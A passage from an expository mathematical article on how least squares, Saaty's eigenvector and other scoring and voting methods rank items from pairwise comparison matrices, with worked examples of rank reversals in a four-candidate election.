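| First example, 2 against 3 | −1 | −1 + 3 = 2 | (−2 + 2)/3 = 0 |
| Second example, 1 against 2 | 1 | −9 + 4 = −5 | (2 − 5)/3 = −1 |

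In the second example, the judge prefers item 1 to item 2, but puts item 3 much further ahead of item 1 than of item 2. The indirect comparison favours item 2 by 5, which is more than twice the direct preference for item 1. With more items, each indirect comparison can be weaker and still contribute to a reversal. For ten items, the eight indirect comparisons overturn a direct one if, on average, they oppose it by more than a quarter of its size.

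The reversal may improve the fit only slightly. In the second example, the least-squares scores have a total squared error of 12. If we don't allow item 2 to overtake item 1, the best scores tie the two items and the error rises to 13.5.

*How to choose a completion method for pairwise comparison matrices* counts both of Magnot's examples as ordinal violations, because its definition includes strict preferences that become ties in the ranking. Under the narrower definition used here, only the second example contains a reversal.

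Carlos Bana e Costa and Jean-Claude Vansnick proposed that scores should never contradict a stated preference, and that a stronger preference should correspond to a larger ratio of scores. *When is the condition of order preservation met?* (2018) discusses both conditions. Sometimes no scores can satisfy both. Suppose A beats B by 1, B beats C by 4 and A beats C by 3. Any scores that rank A above B and B above C put A further ahead of C than B is, but the judge preferred B to C more strongly than A to C.

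### How common are reversals?

The preferences in Magnot's second example are implausibly strong, since a log entry of 9 means that one item is about 8,000 times as good as another, but the reversal doesn't depend on their strength. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) proves that multiplying every log entry by the same positive number leaves the least-squares ranking unchanged. If we multiply the entries by 0.05, item 1 is 5% better than item 2, while item 3 is 57% better than item 1 and 22% better than item 2. Least squares still ranks item 2 above item 1, even though the consistency ratio is now only about 0.01, so passing the usual consistency check doesn't rule out reversals.

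The size of the cyclic part limits which judgements least squares can reverse. The fitted difference is $X_{ij} - R_{ij}$, where $R$ is the cyclic part, so a reversal occurs exactly when $R_{ij}$ has the same sign as $X_{ij}$ and is larger in absolute value. For instance, least squares reverses C's win over D because the cyclic part is 9.5 and the margin is 9. If the cyclic part is small everywhere, only weak preferences can be reversed. This fits the simulations in *Satisfaction of the Condition of Order Preservation* (2019), in which violations became more common as inconsistency increased.

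Furtado and Johnson (2026), in *Rank Reversals in Efficient Vectors for Pairwise Comparisons*, measured how often reversals occur in 50,000 random matrices of each size:

| Items | Pairs that least squares reversed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 27.6% |
| 10 | 37.1% |
| 25 | 41.9% |

The direction of each preference in these matrices was effectively random, so random scores would reverse half the pairs. Some reversals were unavoidable because many of the matrices were cyclic. With three items, a quarter of the sign patterns are cyclic and each needs only one reversal, so a ranking has to reverse only about 8% of pairs on average. For four items, the figure is about 10%. Most of the reversals in these small matrices were therefore avoidable. Judgements from people with real preferences would lead to far fewer reversals, but the table shows that a direct judgement has little effect on the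 ranking when there are many items and the indirect evidence is noise.

### Beating everyone and coming second

An item that beats all the others can fail to come first. In Saari's example with 33 voters, B beats A by 1 and C by 3, while A beats C by 17. The row sums are 16 for A, 4 for B and −20 for C, so A ranks first.

This can happen even to a candidate whom most voters rank first. Suppose three voters rank the candidates A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both rivals by 1, and B beats C by 5. The row sums are 2 for A, 4 for B and −6 for C, so B wins. Every voter ranks B first or second, while two voters rank A last.

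Saari proves that an item that beats all the others never comes last. Its row sum is positive and all the row sums add up to zero, so some other item has a negative sum. It also always ranks above an item that loses to all the others, because that item's row sum is negative. With four or more items, the item that beats all the others can come second to last if the items above it beat the last item by enough.

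When comparisons are missing, an unbeaten item can be ranked below another item even if all preferences are equally strong. *How to choose a completion method for pairwise comparison matrices* gives the smallest such example without a cycle, with seven items and eleven comparisons. Item 1 is compared only with items 2, 6 and 7, and beats all three. If every win counts as 1, the least-squares solution puts item 2 ahead of item 1 by about 0.04. Items 6 and 7 are weak, so beating them by only 1 counts against item 1. This can't happen with complete data, because the row sums then depend only on the number of wins, and the win counts match the ranking.

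A similar problem can affect the *best–worst method*, in which the judge picks the best and worst items and compares the others only with those two. *The logarithmic least squares priorities and ordinal violations in the best–worst method* (Csató, 2025) gives an example with six items. The judge rates the best item twice as good as each of the others, including the worst, but rates the second item 9 times as good as the worst. Together, the two comparisons with the worst item imply that the second item is 4.5 times as good as the best. Least squares gives the second item a weight of 0.278 and the best item 0.264, which reverses the judge's direct comparison of the two.

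The judge's answers are odd, because one would expect the gap between the best and worst items to be the largest. Csató shows that if it is the largest, and the answers are strict preferences on Saaty's whole-number scale, the best and worst items keep their places in the least-squares ranking when there are at most 26 items.

### Adding or removing an item

The order of two items can depend on which others are in the comparison. Removing any one candidate from the election changes the order of the remaining three:

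| Candidates | Row sums | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| All four | B 7, A 5, D −5, C −7 | B, A, D, C |
| Without D | A 12, B 4, C −16 | A, B, C |
| Without C | D 4, B 2, A −6 | D, B, A |
| Without A | B 8, C 4, D −12 | B, C, D |
| Without B | A 4, C −2, D −2 | A, then C and D tied |

Without D, A's row sum is 8 higher than B's. D beats A by 7 and loses to B by 3, so adding D shifts the gap by 10 and puts B ahead by 2, even though the direct judgement between A and B is unchanged.

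Saari traces such changes to the cyclic part. If a matrix is consistent, removing an item doesn't change the differences between the other scores, so their order stays the same. But if the item belongs to a loop, the loop's remaining entries no longer cancel. The row sums of the election's cyclic part were all zero, but without D they are 9.5 for A, 0 for B and −9.5 for C. The fitted differences still favour B over A by 4 to 2.5, but the cyclic part, which had no effect on the ranking when D was included, now puts A first.

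### Which judgements are safe?

Neither problem can arise if row $i$ of the log matrix is at least as large as row $j$ in every column. The sum of row $i$ is then at least as large as that of row $j$, so $i$ is not ranked below $j$. If row $i$ is larger in at least one column, $i$ ranks strictly above $j$.

In column $j$, the condition requires $X_{ij} \ge 0$, so the direct comparison doesn't favour $j$. In any other column $k$, it requires $X_{ik} - X_{jk} = X_{ik} + X_{kj} \ge 0$, so the comparison through $k$ doesn't favour $j$ either. The average of these comparisons therefore can't favour $j$. The condition still holds if we remove other items, but adding a new one may break it.

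*Investigating Conditions Ensuring Reliability of the Priority Vectors* (Cavallo, D'Apuzzo and Basile, 2014) shows that if all the rows can be ordered in this way, the scores reproduce the judge's ranking. The rows can be ordered this way for the judge who answered "twice", "three times" and "four times", and for the margins among A, B and C when D is absent.

In the full election, no row is at least as large as another in every column, so the condition doesn't guarantee that any judgement will be preserved. Least squares may still preserve them, since the indirect comparisons may partly cancel. For example, B stays ranked above D because the comparison through C favours B by 14, while the comparison through A favours D by only 8.

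Cavallo and colleagues also give an example in which the condition fails for two items that the judge considers equal, the second and third of four. The second is half as good as the first and twice as good as the last, while the third is a third as good as the first and 5 times as good as the last. Least squares ranks the third above the second because the third's larger lead over the last item outweighs its larger deficit to the first.

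### Is a reversal a mistake?

Defenders of least squares argue that a ranking need not match as many direct judgements as possible, because comparisons with C and D also provide evidence about A and B. If a careful judge slightly prefers A to B, but rates B much further above the other items than A, the direct judgement between A and B may be wrong.

Saari gives a further argument for ranking items only by their fitted differences. Each item's gains in the cyclic part equal its losses, so he argues that this part favours no item and should count as a complete tie. Zwicker had earlier split election margins into the same two parts in *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, using methods from the analysis of electrical circuits.

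Saari divides the 33 voters in the election into two groups. Among 18 of them, A beats B by 4, B beats C by 8 and A beats C by 12, so the margins are consistent and A is clearly first. The other 15 split equally among the rankings B, A, C; A, C, B; and C, B, A. Each candidate is first, second and last equally often, so this group seems to have no collective preference. But it prefers B to A by 10 votes to 5, which turns A's lead of 4 over B into a deficit of 1 when the groups are combined. Saari concludes that B beats both rivals only because of the second group, which as a whole favours nobody. The cycle in this group does not affect the least-squares ranking, which puts A first.

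Risse (2005), in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, replies that removing such a group treats the candidates equally but is not neutral, because it takes away ten votes for B over A and only five for A over B. By contrast, removing two voters with exactly opposite rankings takes one vote from each side of every pair. The 15 voters therefore amount to a tie if we want to measure each candidate's support across the ballots, but not if we want the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes. Risse considers both aims reasonable and concludes that neither side can refute the other without assuming its own aim.

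Removing a candidate creates a further difficulty for Saari's argument. With D in the election, least squares splits A's win of 1 over B into a fitted difference of −0.5 and a cyclic part of 1.5. Without D, the fitted difference is 2.67 and the cyclic part is −1.67. Compared with the fitted difference, the same margin is too favourable to A with D in the election and not favourable enough without D. If the cyclic part is noise, then the noise in a comparison of A and B depends on which other candidates are standing.

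A defender can accept this and reply that D provides evidence about A and B. Risse quotes a version of this reply by the philosopher Michael Dummett. The Borda count measures how strongly a voter prefers one option to another by the number of options the voter ranks between them. More options make this measure finer, so we should expect them to change some results.

The reply is convincing only if the new item adds information. Suppose a copy of C enters the election, ties with C and has the same margins as C against everyone else. The row sums become 16 for A, 12 for B, −7 each for C and its copy, and −14 for D. A now ranks above B, although the copy adds no information about them beyond C's margins. Least squares counts the copy as independent evidence, so anyone who can nominate similar options can influence the result.

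For a single judge, there are no groups of voters to cancel out, so the defence depends mainly on the earlier argument from random errors. That argument doesn't apply to a judge who is sure of the directions but only guessing at the sizes, because the guessed sizes can then make the ranking contradict directions the judge is sure of.

### Magnot's alternative

Magnot concludes from the three-item examples that least squares is unsuitable for preserving a strict ranking, and proposes to look for a consistent matrix without ties by minimising a function:

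$$\Phi(A) = \left(\prod_{i<j} \frac{ii(A)}{(\ln a_{ij})^2 + ii(A)^{n(n+1)/2}}\right) \sum_{i<j}\left((\ln a_{ij})^4 + 1\right).$$

Here $ii(A)$ is any inconsistency index, such as Koczkodaj's, that is zero only for consistent matrices. If $A$ is consistent and has no ties, every factor in the product is zero, so $\Phi(A) = 0$. If $A$ is inconsistent, $\Phi(A)$ is positive. $\Phi$ is not defined for consistent matrices with ties, and Magnot shows that it grows without limit along sequences that approach consistency while keeping one pair tied.

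The function contains no term for closeness to the original judgements. Its minimum value is zero, which it reaches at every consistent matrix without ties, including one that reverses all the judge's preferences. The original matrix can affect the result only as the starting point of the search. Even if that matrix is acyclic, the search may change its ranking. The barrier against ties is infinite only in the limit of consistency, so an entry may pass through zero and change sign during the search.

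Magnot suggests using the gradient method, which repeatedly changes the entries in the direction that reduces $\Phi$ fastest, but leaves the study of this minimisation open. Magnot conjectures that most algorithms will reach a consistent matrix with a strict ranking, without entries that grow indefinitely. The evidence against indefinite growth is a calculation in which $\Phi$ grows when one entry grows and the inconsistency index stays constant.

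A pure cycle shows that this safeguard can fail. Take the earlier cycle in which three items beat one another by the same log margin $c$. If the index ignores labels, the gradient has the same symmetry as the matrix, so the method changes all three margins equally and the matrix remains a pure cycle. With Koczkodaj's index, the values are:

| Margin $c$ | $\Phi$ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.4 |
| 1 | 0.98 |
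| 2 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.03 |

The function falls towards zero as the cycle gets stronger, so minimising it drives the three preferences further apart without producing a ranking. A small random change to the starting matrix would break the symmetry, but any resulting ranking would depend on that change.

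## Do other ways of fitting scores give the same ranking?

Other methods often give a different ranking. In the election, least squares puts B first, but other standard methods fitted to the same six margins put B first, second or last. For three items, the eigenvector used in the AHP always gives the same scores as least squares, but for four or more the scores can differ.

### Saaty's eigenvector

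The AHP takes its scores from the *principal eigenvector*, the eigenvector that belongs to the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of ratios. To calculate it, give every item the same weight, replace each weight $w_i$ by $\sum_j a_{ij}w_j$, rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and repeat until they stop changing. The result satisfies

$$w_i = \frac{1}{\lambda_{\max}}\sum_j a_{ij}w_j.$$

Each product $a_{ij}w_j$ estimates the weight of item $i$. If item $j$ has a weight of 0.2 and item $i$ is twice as good, item $i$ should have a weight of 0.4. The eigenvector makes every weight proportional to the arithmetic mean of these estimates. Least squares uses their geometric mean, since its score $s_i$ is the average of $s_j + X_{ij}$.

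The two means treat wins and losses differently. The geometric mean of 2 and 1/2 is 1, but their arithmetic mean is 1.25. The eigenvector therefore tends to favour an item with one very large win, even if the item also has an equally large loss.

The election shows the effect. The eigenvector needs ratios, so let $a_{ij} = e^{X_{ij}/10}$, which turns a margin of 1 into a ratio of 1.1 and a margin of 11 into a ratio of 3. The weights are then 0.289 for A, 0.255 for B, 0.233 for D and 0.223 for C, so A wins. These are the estimates behind the first two weights:

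| | From A | From B | From C | From D | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.289 | 0.282 | 0.670 | 0.116 | 0.339 | 0.282 |
| **B** | 0.261 | 0.255 | 0.368 | 0.315 | 0.300 | 0.296 |

A's large win over C raises its arithmetic mean above B's, although B has the higher geometric mean.

The result can also depend on whether we ask a judge how much better or how much worse each item is. Bozóki and Csató (2026), in *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method*, point out that a judge could just as well say how much worse. The answers would then form the transposed matrix, and the scores would be the reciprocals of the entries of its eigenvector. In the election, this gives 0.338 for B, 0.259 for A, 0.203 for D and 0.200 for C, so B wins. Least squares gives the same ranking either way, because transposing the matrix only changes the sign of every score.

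Bozóki and Csató reproduce a five-item matrix for which the two questions give exactly opposite rankings. In another example, the two questions give different winners even though the consistency ratio is 0.08, which passes the usual check. Simulations suggest that such conflicts are usually milder and the least-squares scores tend to lie between the two sets of eigenvector scores.

### Minimising the largest error

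If we replace the arithmetic mean by the maximum, we get the *tropical eigenvector*. ("Tropical" is the name for a kind of arithmetic in which taking the maximum replaces addition.) In logarithms, its scores $m_i$ satisfy

$$m_i = \max_j\left(X_{ij} + m_j\right) - \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the highest average entry around any loop.

In the election, the loop through A, C and D has the highest average, $(11+9+7)/3 = 9$. If A's score is 0, the equations give −2 for both C and D. B's best estimate comes from C, so B's score is $5 - 2 - 9 = -6$. This ranks A first, C and D tied for second, and B last, whereas least squares ranks B first.

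Tran explains that the tropical eigenvector minimises the largest error in any comparison. Least squares instead minimises the sum of the squared errors. No scores can bring the largest error in the election below 9, because score differences cancel around the loop through A, C and D, so the three errors there must add up to 27.

The same argument shows why B's last place means little. The loop without B already forces an error of 9, so B can have any score from −6 to 8 without increasing the largest error. The tropical eigenvector gives B the lowest of these scores. If we instead record how much worse each candidate is than the others, it gives B the highest, and B comes first.

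### Changing the strength of every preference

Dividing the margins by 10 was an arbitrary choice. Another divisor would raise every ratio $a_{ij}$ to the same power, which changes the strength of all the preferences but not their directions or relative sizes. As we saw earlier, this never changes a least-squares ranking, but it can change the eigenvector's:

| Ratios | A | B | C | D | Ranking | Consistency ratio (random average 0.90) |
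|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e^{X_{ij}/100}$ | 0.2532 | 0.2540 | 0.2457 | 0.2470 | B, A, D, C | 0.002 |
| $e^{X_{ij}/10}$ | 0.289 | 0.255 | 0.223 | 0.233 | A, B, D, C | 0.26 |
| $e^{X_{ij}/5}$ | 0.347 | 0.196 | 0.225 | 0.231 | A, D, C, B | 1.4 |

The strongest preference in the last row is a ratio of 9, the top of Saaty's scale. B falls from first to last even though no preference changes direction. The last two matrices fail the usual consistency check, but A overtakes B at about $e^{X_{ij}/37}$, where the consistency ratio is only about 0.02.

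Tran (2012), in *HodgeRank is the limit of Perron Rank*, explains the pattern. Tran raises every ratio to the power $k$, calculates the eigenvector, and takes the $k$th root of each weight. As $k$ approaches zero, the results approach the least-squares scores. As $k$ grows, they approach the tropical eigenvector, provided that it is unique. Power means behave the same way, moving from the geometric mean towards the maximum as the exponent grows. The eigenvector of weak preferences therefore gives the same ranking as least squares unless least squares produces a tie, while the eigenvector of very strong preferences depends mostly on the loop with the highest average.

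Petróczy and Csató (2019), in *Revenue allocation in Formula One*, use pairwise comparisons to divide prize money among racing teams. The exponent controls how unequal the payments are, and changing it shouldn't change the teams' ranking. They call this requirement *scale invariance*. In their data, the eigenvector method violates it.

The axiom makes sense when the unit of preference is arbitrary, as with election margins. It is less compelling if a judge literally means "three times as good", because squaring that answer gives "nine times as good", which is a different judgement. But people who use Saaty's scale often choose numbers to represent words such as "moderate" or "strong", so those numbers may be partly arbitrary too.

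### How different can the rankings be?

Tran proves that the methods can disagree completely when there are four or more items. For any two of least squares, the principal eigenvector and the tropical eigenvector, and any two rankings, some matrix gives the first ranking under one method and the second under the other.

For least squares and the tropical eigenvector, the proof starts with a matrix whose tropical scores are all different and whose rows each sum to zero, which makes the least-squares scores equal. Relabelling the items puts the tropical scores in any order we like. We then add a small consistent matrix with the ranking we want from least squares. The least-squares scores now depend only on the added matrix, so they give its ranking, while the tropical scores change too little to alter their order. Raising the ratios to a high power extends the result to the principal eigenvector,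 which then ranks the items as the tropical eigenvector does.

The theorem shows only what is possible, which may not be typical. In the matrices the proof constructs for least squares, the cyclic part is far larger than the score differences, so the least-squares ranking reflects little of the judgements. But large disagreements don't require extreme matrices. Tran gives a four-item example in which no preference is stronger than 1.6 to 1 and the consistency ratio is about 0.08. Least squares and the principal eigenvector both rank the items 3, 4, 1, 2, while the tropical eigenvector ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4.

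### A space habitat and simulated judgements

*Ranking stability under uniform preference intensification in pairwise comparison matrices* (Calvo and Mazurek, 2026) includes a practical example from a NASA manual. NASA compared 20 possible features of a habitat for the Lunar Gateway, a planned space station near the Moon. The manual uses the number 2 to represent a preference, but other numbers are possible because the comparisons record only which feature is preferred or that two are tied.

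For the first six features, the consistency ratio is 0.08, which passes the usual check. The eigenvector gives a weight of 0.163 to trash removal and 0.161 to a table, so trash removal comes third and the table fourth. Representing a preference by 6 instead of 2 changes the weights to 0.137 and 0.146, so the two features swap places.

Least squares ties these two features whatever number we choose for a preference, because each wins two comparisons and loses two. The original comparison between them favours the table, and a strict ranking with the table third agrees with every strict preference among the six features. The eigenvector therefore reverses this judgement unnecessarily when a preference counts as 2, but preserves it when a preference counts as 6.

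Calvo and Mazurek then generated 5,000 random patterns for each number of items from three to nine. In each comparison, a win for either item and a tie were equally likely. They calculated the eigenvector with a preference strength of 2 and checked whether any strength from 3 to 9 changed the ranking:

| Items | Ranking changed | Ranking changed, among matrices that passed the consistency check | Top item changed |
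|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 36.3% | 26.5% | 6.8% |
| 6 | 60.9% | 52.3% | 10.6% |
| 9 | 94.5% | 94.2% | 15.5% |

The figures are high partly because a ranking of nine items counts as changed if the order of any one of its 36 pairs changes, including when a tie becomes a strict preference. The top item changed much less often. Random patterns also contain more contradictions than most people's judgements would, so these percentages are not estimates of how often real AHP rankings depend on the scale. They do show that passing the consistency check gives little protection against this dependence, at least for this kind of matrix.

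In a second simulation, Calvo and Mazurek drew the strength of each strict preference at random between 1.2 and 9, then squared every ratio. The ranking changed in 14.1% of cases with four items and 94.8% with nine. However, these matrices were extremely inconsistent. None of the 5,000 with seven items passed the usual consistency check, so a careful analyst would have questioned the judgements before using any of the rankings.

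### Minimising absolute errors

Squaring the errors gives a large error much more influence than a small one. We can reduce this influence by minimising the sum of the absolute errors instead:

$$\sum_{i<j}\left|X_{ij} - s_i + s_j\right|.$$

Jiang and colleagues suggest minimising absolute errors as a more robust alternative to least squares. Suppose that one judgement in an otherwise consistent eight-item matrix is wrong by a factor of 8. Least squares spreads the error over the whole matrix, and the fitted ratio for that pair is wrong by a factor of 1.7. Minimising absolute errors recovers the correct scores, because changing either item's score to fit the wrong judgement better would add as much error to each of six correct judgements as it removed from the wrong one. This works for any single wrong judgement when there are at least four items.

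In the election, the best scores are 0 for A, −1 for B, −4 for D and −6 for C. The ranking is A, B, D, C, and the total absolute error is 27, compared with 30 for the least-squares scores. The fit reproduces all three of B's margins exactly and puts the whole error on the loop through A, C and D:

| Comparison | Margin | Fitted difference | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
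| A against C | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| A against D | −7 | 4 | 11 |
| B against C | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B against D | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C against D | 9 | −2 | 11 |

No scores can do better, since the errors around that loop must add up to 27. Jiang and colleagues generalize this argument. The smallest possible total error equals the largest value of $\sum_{i<j} X_{ij}y_{ij}$, where $y$ is a cyclic flow (a skew-symmetric matrix whose rows all sum to zero) with entries between −1 and 1. In the election, a flow of 1 around A, C and D gives the maximum.

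There is always a best fit that reproduces a spanning tree of comparisons exactly, as this one does with the three comparisons involving B. Least squares instead averages over all the spanning trees. Relying on one tree helps if most judgements are accurate and a few are badly wrong, but it discards useful evidence if every judgement contains a little noise.

There may also be more than one best fit. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 1. Equal scores give a total error of 3, and so do scores of 1, 0 and −1, which rank the items A, B, C. By symmetry, the rankings B, C, A and C, A, B fit equally well. A program that returns only one solution could report any of these rankings, even though the data don't favour it.

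### Fitting probabilities of winning

The Bradley–Terry model, in which item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $w_i/(w_i+w_j)$, fits weights to counts of wins rather than to ratios that a judge has stated. The maximum likelihood method chooses the weights that make the observed results as probable as possible. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ beat $j$, it maximises

$$\sum_{i \ne j} n_{ij}\ln\frac{w_i}{w_i+w_j}.$$

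Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives

$$\sum_{j \ne i} n_{ij} = \sum_{j \ne i} N_{ij}\,\frac{w_i}{w_i+w_j},$$

where $N_{ij} = n_{ij} + n_{ji}$ is the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$. The left side is the number of wins item $i$ has, and the right side is the number the model expects, so the fitted model reproduces every item's total.

If every pair has the same number of comparisons, an item with a larger weight also has a larger expected total number of wins, so ranking by weights is the same as ranking by total wins. Like the Borda count, this gives the least-squares ranking of the margins, so the 27 voters constructed earlier for the election again give B, A, D, C.

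The fitted probabilities match the individual contests poorly. The model gives A a 56% chance of beating C, although 70% of voters preferred A. It gives C a 49% chance of beating D, although 67% of voters preferred C. Any single set of weights fits a strong cycle poorly, so some extensions of the model add cyclic terms.

Least squares can give a different ranking if we apply it to the logarithms of the win ratios instead of the margins. Suppose we compare each pair of A, B and C 100 times. B beats A by 56 to 44, A beats C by 99 to 1, and B beats C by 90 to 10. B has 146 wins and A has 143, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first. But the logarithm of A's win ratio against C is 4.6 and B's is only 2.2, so least squares ranks A first.

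The Bradley–Terry ranking is safer here because the ratio of 99 to 1 depends on very few results. One more loss to C would cut the ratio from 99 to 49 but reduce A's total wins only from 143 to 142. Weighted least squares can reduce the difference by giving less weight to lopsided contests.

The model can also handle a perfect record against one opponent without an invented finite ratio. This requires that, however the items are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. An item that never loses breaks this condition, and raising its weight always makes the results more probable. The model therefore has no finite solution when each pair is compared only once and the results fit a strict ranking.

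### Axioms and the case for the eigenvector

Another way to compare methods is to list properties that scores should have and ask which methods satisfy them. Csató (2017), in *A characterization of the Logarithmic Least Squares Method*, proves that only least squares has these two properties:

- If the matrix is consistent, the scores reproduce it exactly.
- Multiplying the three ratios around any triad's loop by the same number doesn't change the scores.

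The proof uses the earlier result that the cyclic part of any matrix is a sum of triad loops. By the second property, we can remove these loops without changing the scores. This leaves the consistent matrix of fitted differences, and the first property determines its scores.

Csató shows that the eigenvector fails the second property, using a matrix in which item 1 is 8 times as good as item 4 and all other comparisons are ties. Items 2 and 3 both have a weight of 0.218. Multiplying each ratio around the loop from 1 to 2 to 4 and back to 1 by 2 changes the weights of items 2 and 3 to 0.226 and 0.239. Item 3 moves ahead of item 2, even though item 3 isn't in the loop.

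The second property is also the weak point of the argument, because it assumes that loops carry no information about the ranking. Saari and Risse disagree about whether they do. Csató claims only that anyone who accepts both properties must use least squares.

Other axioms lead to other methods. Csató describes work from the 1980s in which Fichtner derived least squares from four axioms, one of them about raising all the ratios to a power. Replacing that axiom with one about preserving ranks gives the eigenvector method. The choice of method therefore depends on which axioms we find convincing.

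Group decisions are a more practical reason to prefer least squares. With least squares, combining the judges' matrices before scoring gives the same result as combining their separate scores, whereas the eigenvector can give conflicting results. Bozóki and Csató reproduce an example with two judges in which the eigenvector ranks the first item highest for each judge but the second item highest for the combined matrix.

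Saaty (2001), in *Decision-making with the AHP*, rejects choosing scores by how closely they fit the judgements. There are infinitely many ways to measure closeness, and they can lead to different rankings. Saaty argues that a ranking should instead reflect how strongly each item dominates the others, both directly and through chains of comparisons.

Powers of the matrix measure this dominance. The $(i,j)$ entry of $A^2$ is the sum of $a_{ik}a_{kj}$ over every intermediate item $k$, which is the total strength of all two-step chains from $i$ to $j$. Higher powers do the same for longer chains. If we take the row sums of each power, rescale them to add up to 1 and average them over more and more powers, the result approaches the principal eigenvector.

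This gives the eigenvector a clear meaning, but it doesn't show that other methods ignore indirect comparisons. Least squares also uses every two-step chain, but it averages the logarithms of the strengths, whereas Saaty adds the strengths themselves. Two chains with strengths of 9 and 1/9 cancel out in least squares, but their arithmetic mean is 4.6, which counts as strong evidence for the first item. Saaty's argument also applies equally well to how much worse each item is, which can give a different ranking.

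Saaty limits the claim to nearly consistent matrices and considers a ranking from strongly inconsistent judgements meaningless. That would rule out the election matrix with entries $e^{X_{ij}/10}$, but the NASA matrix passes Saaty's own check, so some of the disagreement remains. In *On the Measurement of Intangibles* (Saaty, 2013), Saaty still describes the eigenvector as necessary when judgements are inconsistent, and Bozóki and Csató report that it remains the most popular method.

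### Can we improve the fit for free?

We can also test scores without choosing a single measure of error, by checking whether they are *Pareto efficient*. A set of scores is Pareto efficient if no other set fits every judgement at least as well and at least one judgement better.

The eigenvector scores for the election at $e^{X_{ij}/10}$ fail. B's weight is too low in all three of its comparisons:

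| | Judgement | Fitted ratio | Ratio if B's weight is 0.261 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 0.905 | 0.884 | 0.905 |
| B against C | 1.649 | 1.145 | 1.172 |
| B against D | 1.350 | 1.095 | 1.121 |

Raising B's weight from 0.255 to 0.261 improves the fit to all three judgements that involve B without changing the other three fitted ratios. The tropical scores can be improved in the same way. Raising B's score from −6 to −1 reduces the errors in its comparisons from 5, 9 and 7 to 0, 4 and 2, and moves B from last place to second.

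This can also happen when the judgements are fairly consistent. *Efficiency analysis of simple perturbed pairwise comparison matrices* (2015) gives a four-item matrix with a consistency ratio of about 0.06. The judge considers the first two items equal, but the eigenvector gives them weights of 0.0778 and 0.0773. Raising the second weight to match the first improves the fit to all three comparisons involving the second item. Bozóki and Fülöp (2016), in *Efficient weight vectors from pairwise comparison matrices*, prove that the eigenvector is always *weakly* efficient, meaning that no other scores improve the fit to every judgement at once. They also provide linear programs that find a better set of scores when one exists.

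*Geometry of efficient weight vectors* (Ábele-Nagy, Bozóki and Szádoczki, 2025) describes a graphical test for efficiency that Blanquero and colleagues devised in 2006. In this test, an arrow goes from $i$ to $j$ if the fitted ratio $w_i/w_j$ is at least as large as the judgement $a_{ij}$. The scores are efficient if and only if we can follow arrows from every item to every other item. For the eigenvector scores in the election, no arrow leaves B, because all of B's fitted ratios are smaller than the corresponding judgements.

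Least-squares scores always pass the efficiency test. An arrow runs from $i$ to $j$ exactly when the entry $R_{ij}$ of the cyclic part is zero or negative. If the items are split into any two groups, the entries from one group to the other sum to zero, because every row of $R$ sums to zero and entries within a group cancel in pairs. These entries can't all be positive, so at least one arrow leads from each group to the other, and every item can reach every other item. Furtado and Johnson (2025), in *Exact bounds for efficient consistent matrices obtained from a reciprocal matrix*, report more generally that any weighted geometric mean of the matrix's columns is efficient.

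They treat efficiency as a minimum requirement, and it leaves many rankings possible. Any scores that reproduce a spanning tree of comparisons exactly are efficient, because every comparison in the tree gives an arrow in both directions. In the election, using only B's comparisons gives the ranking A, B, D, C, while using only D's gives C, B, D, A. Both sets of scores are efficient, although A moves from first to last.

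## Which judgements must be reversed to leave a ranking?

In the election among A, B, C and D, reversing one margin, D's win over A, is enough to leave a ranking. Both circular triads contain that win, and the other five margins fit the ranking A, B, C, D. Neither least squares nor the eigenvector method produces this ranking, because both compute scores first and the reversals follow from the scores. Other methods select the reversals directly and don't need scores.

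### Three ways to count the cost

Three voting rules do this, and they differ in what they count as a cost:

- *Slater's rule* picks the ranking that reverses the fewest judgements.
- The *Kemeny–Young rule* picks the ranking with the smallest total of reversed margins.
- *Ranked Pairs*, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, goes through the judgements from strongest to weakest. It keeps each one unless it would close a cycle with those it has already kept.

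In the election, Ranked Pairs first keeps A's win over C by 11 and C's win over D by 9. D's win over A by 7 would complete a cycle, so the rule skips it. The remaining three wins create no cycle, and the final ranking is A, B, C, D.

The other two rules both give the ranking A, B, C, D. Any ranking must reverse at least one margin in the loop through A, C and D, and the smallest of the three is 7. A, B, C, D reverses only that margin, so no ranking can reverse fewer margins or a smaller total. The least-squares ranking B, A, D, C reverses margins of 1, 7 and 9, which add up to 17.

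We can improve the least-squares ranking by swapping neighbours. It places B directly above A, although A beat B, and D directly above C, although C beat D. Swapping two neighbours changes only the comparison between them, so each swap removes a reversal without adding another. The two swaps produce A, B, C, D. As Aazami and Bray show, every item in the winning ranking under any of these rules therefore beats the one directly below it, provided that no margins are tied. Only 5 of the 24 possible rankings of the election meet this condition.

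The three rules can also disagree completely. Keep the same winner in every pair, but change the margins as follows: A beats B by 9 and C by 1, B beats C by 11 and D by 5, C beats D by 7, and D beats A by 13. The same five rankings pass the test:

| Ranking | Reversed margins | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 13 | 1 | 13 |
| B, C, D, A | 9, 1 | 2 | 10 |
| D, A, B, C | 7, 5 | 2 | 12 |
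| B, D, A, C | 9, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| C, D, A, B | 11, 5, 1 | 3 | 17 |

Slater's rule gives the ranking A, B, C, D and the Kemeny–Young rule gives B, C, D, A, so A comes first under Slater's rule and last under Kemeny–Young. Ranked Pairs keeps the judgements with margins of 13, 11 and 9, which already determine the ranking D, A, B, C. Least squares gives a fourth ranking: B, D, A, C.

### One family of rules

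Aazami and Bray join the three rules in one family. For a positive number $p$, they choose the ranking that minimises

$$\sum_{\text{reversed pairs}} |X_{ij}|^p.$$

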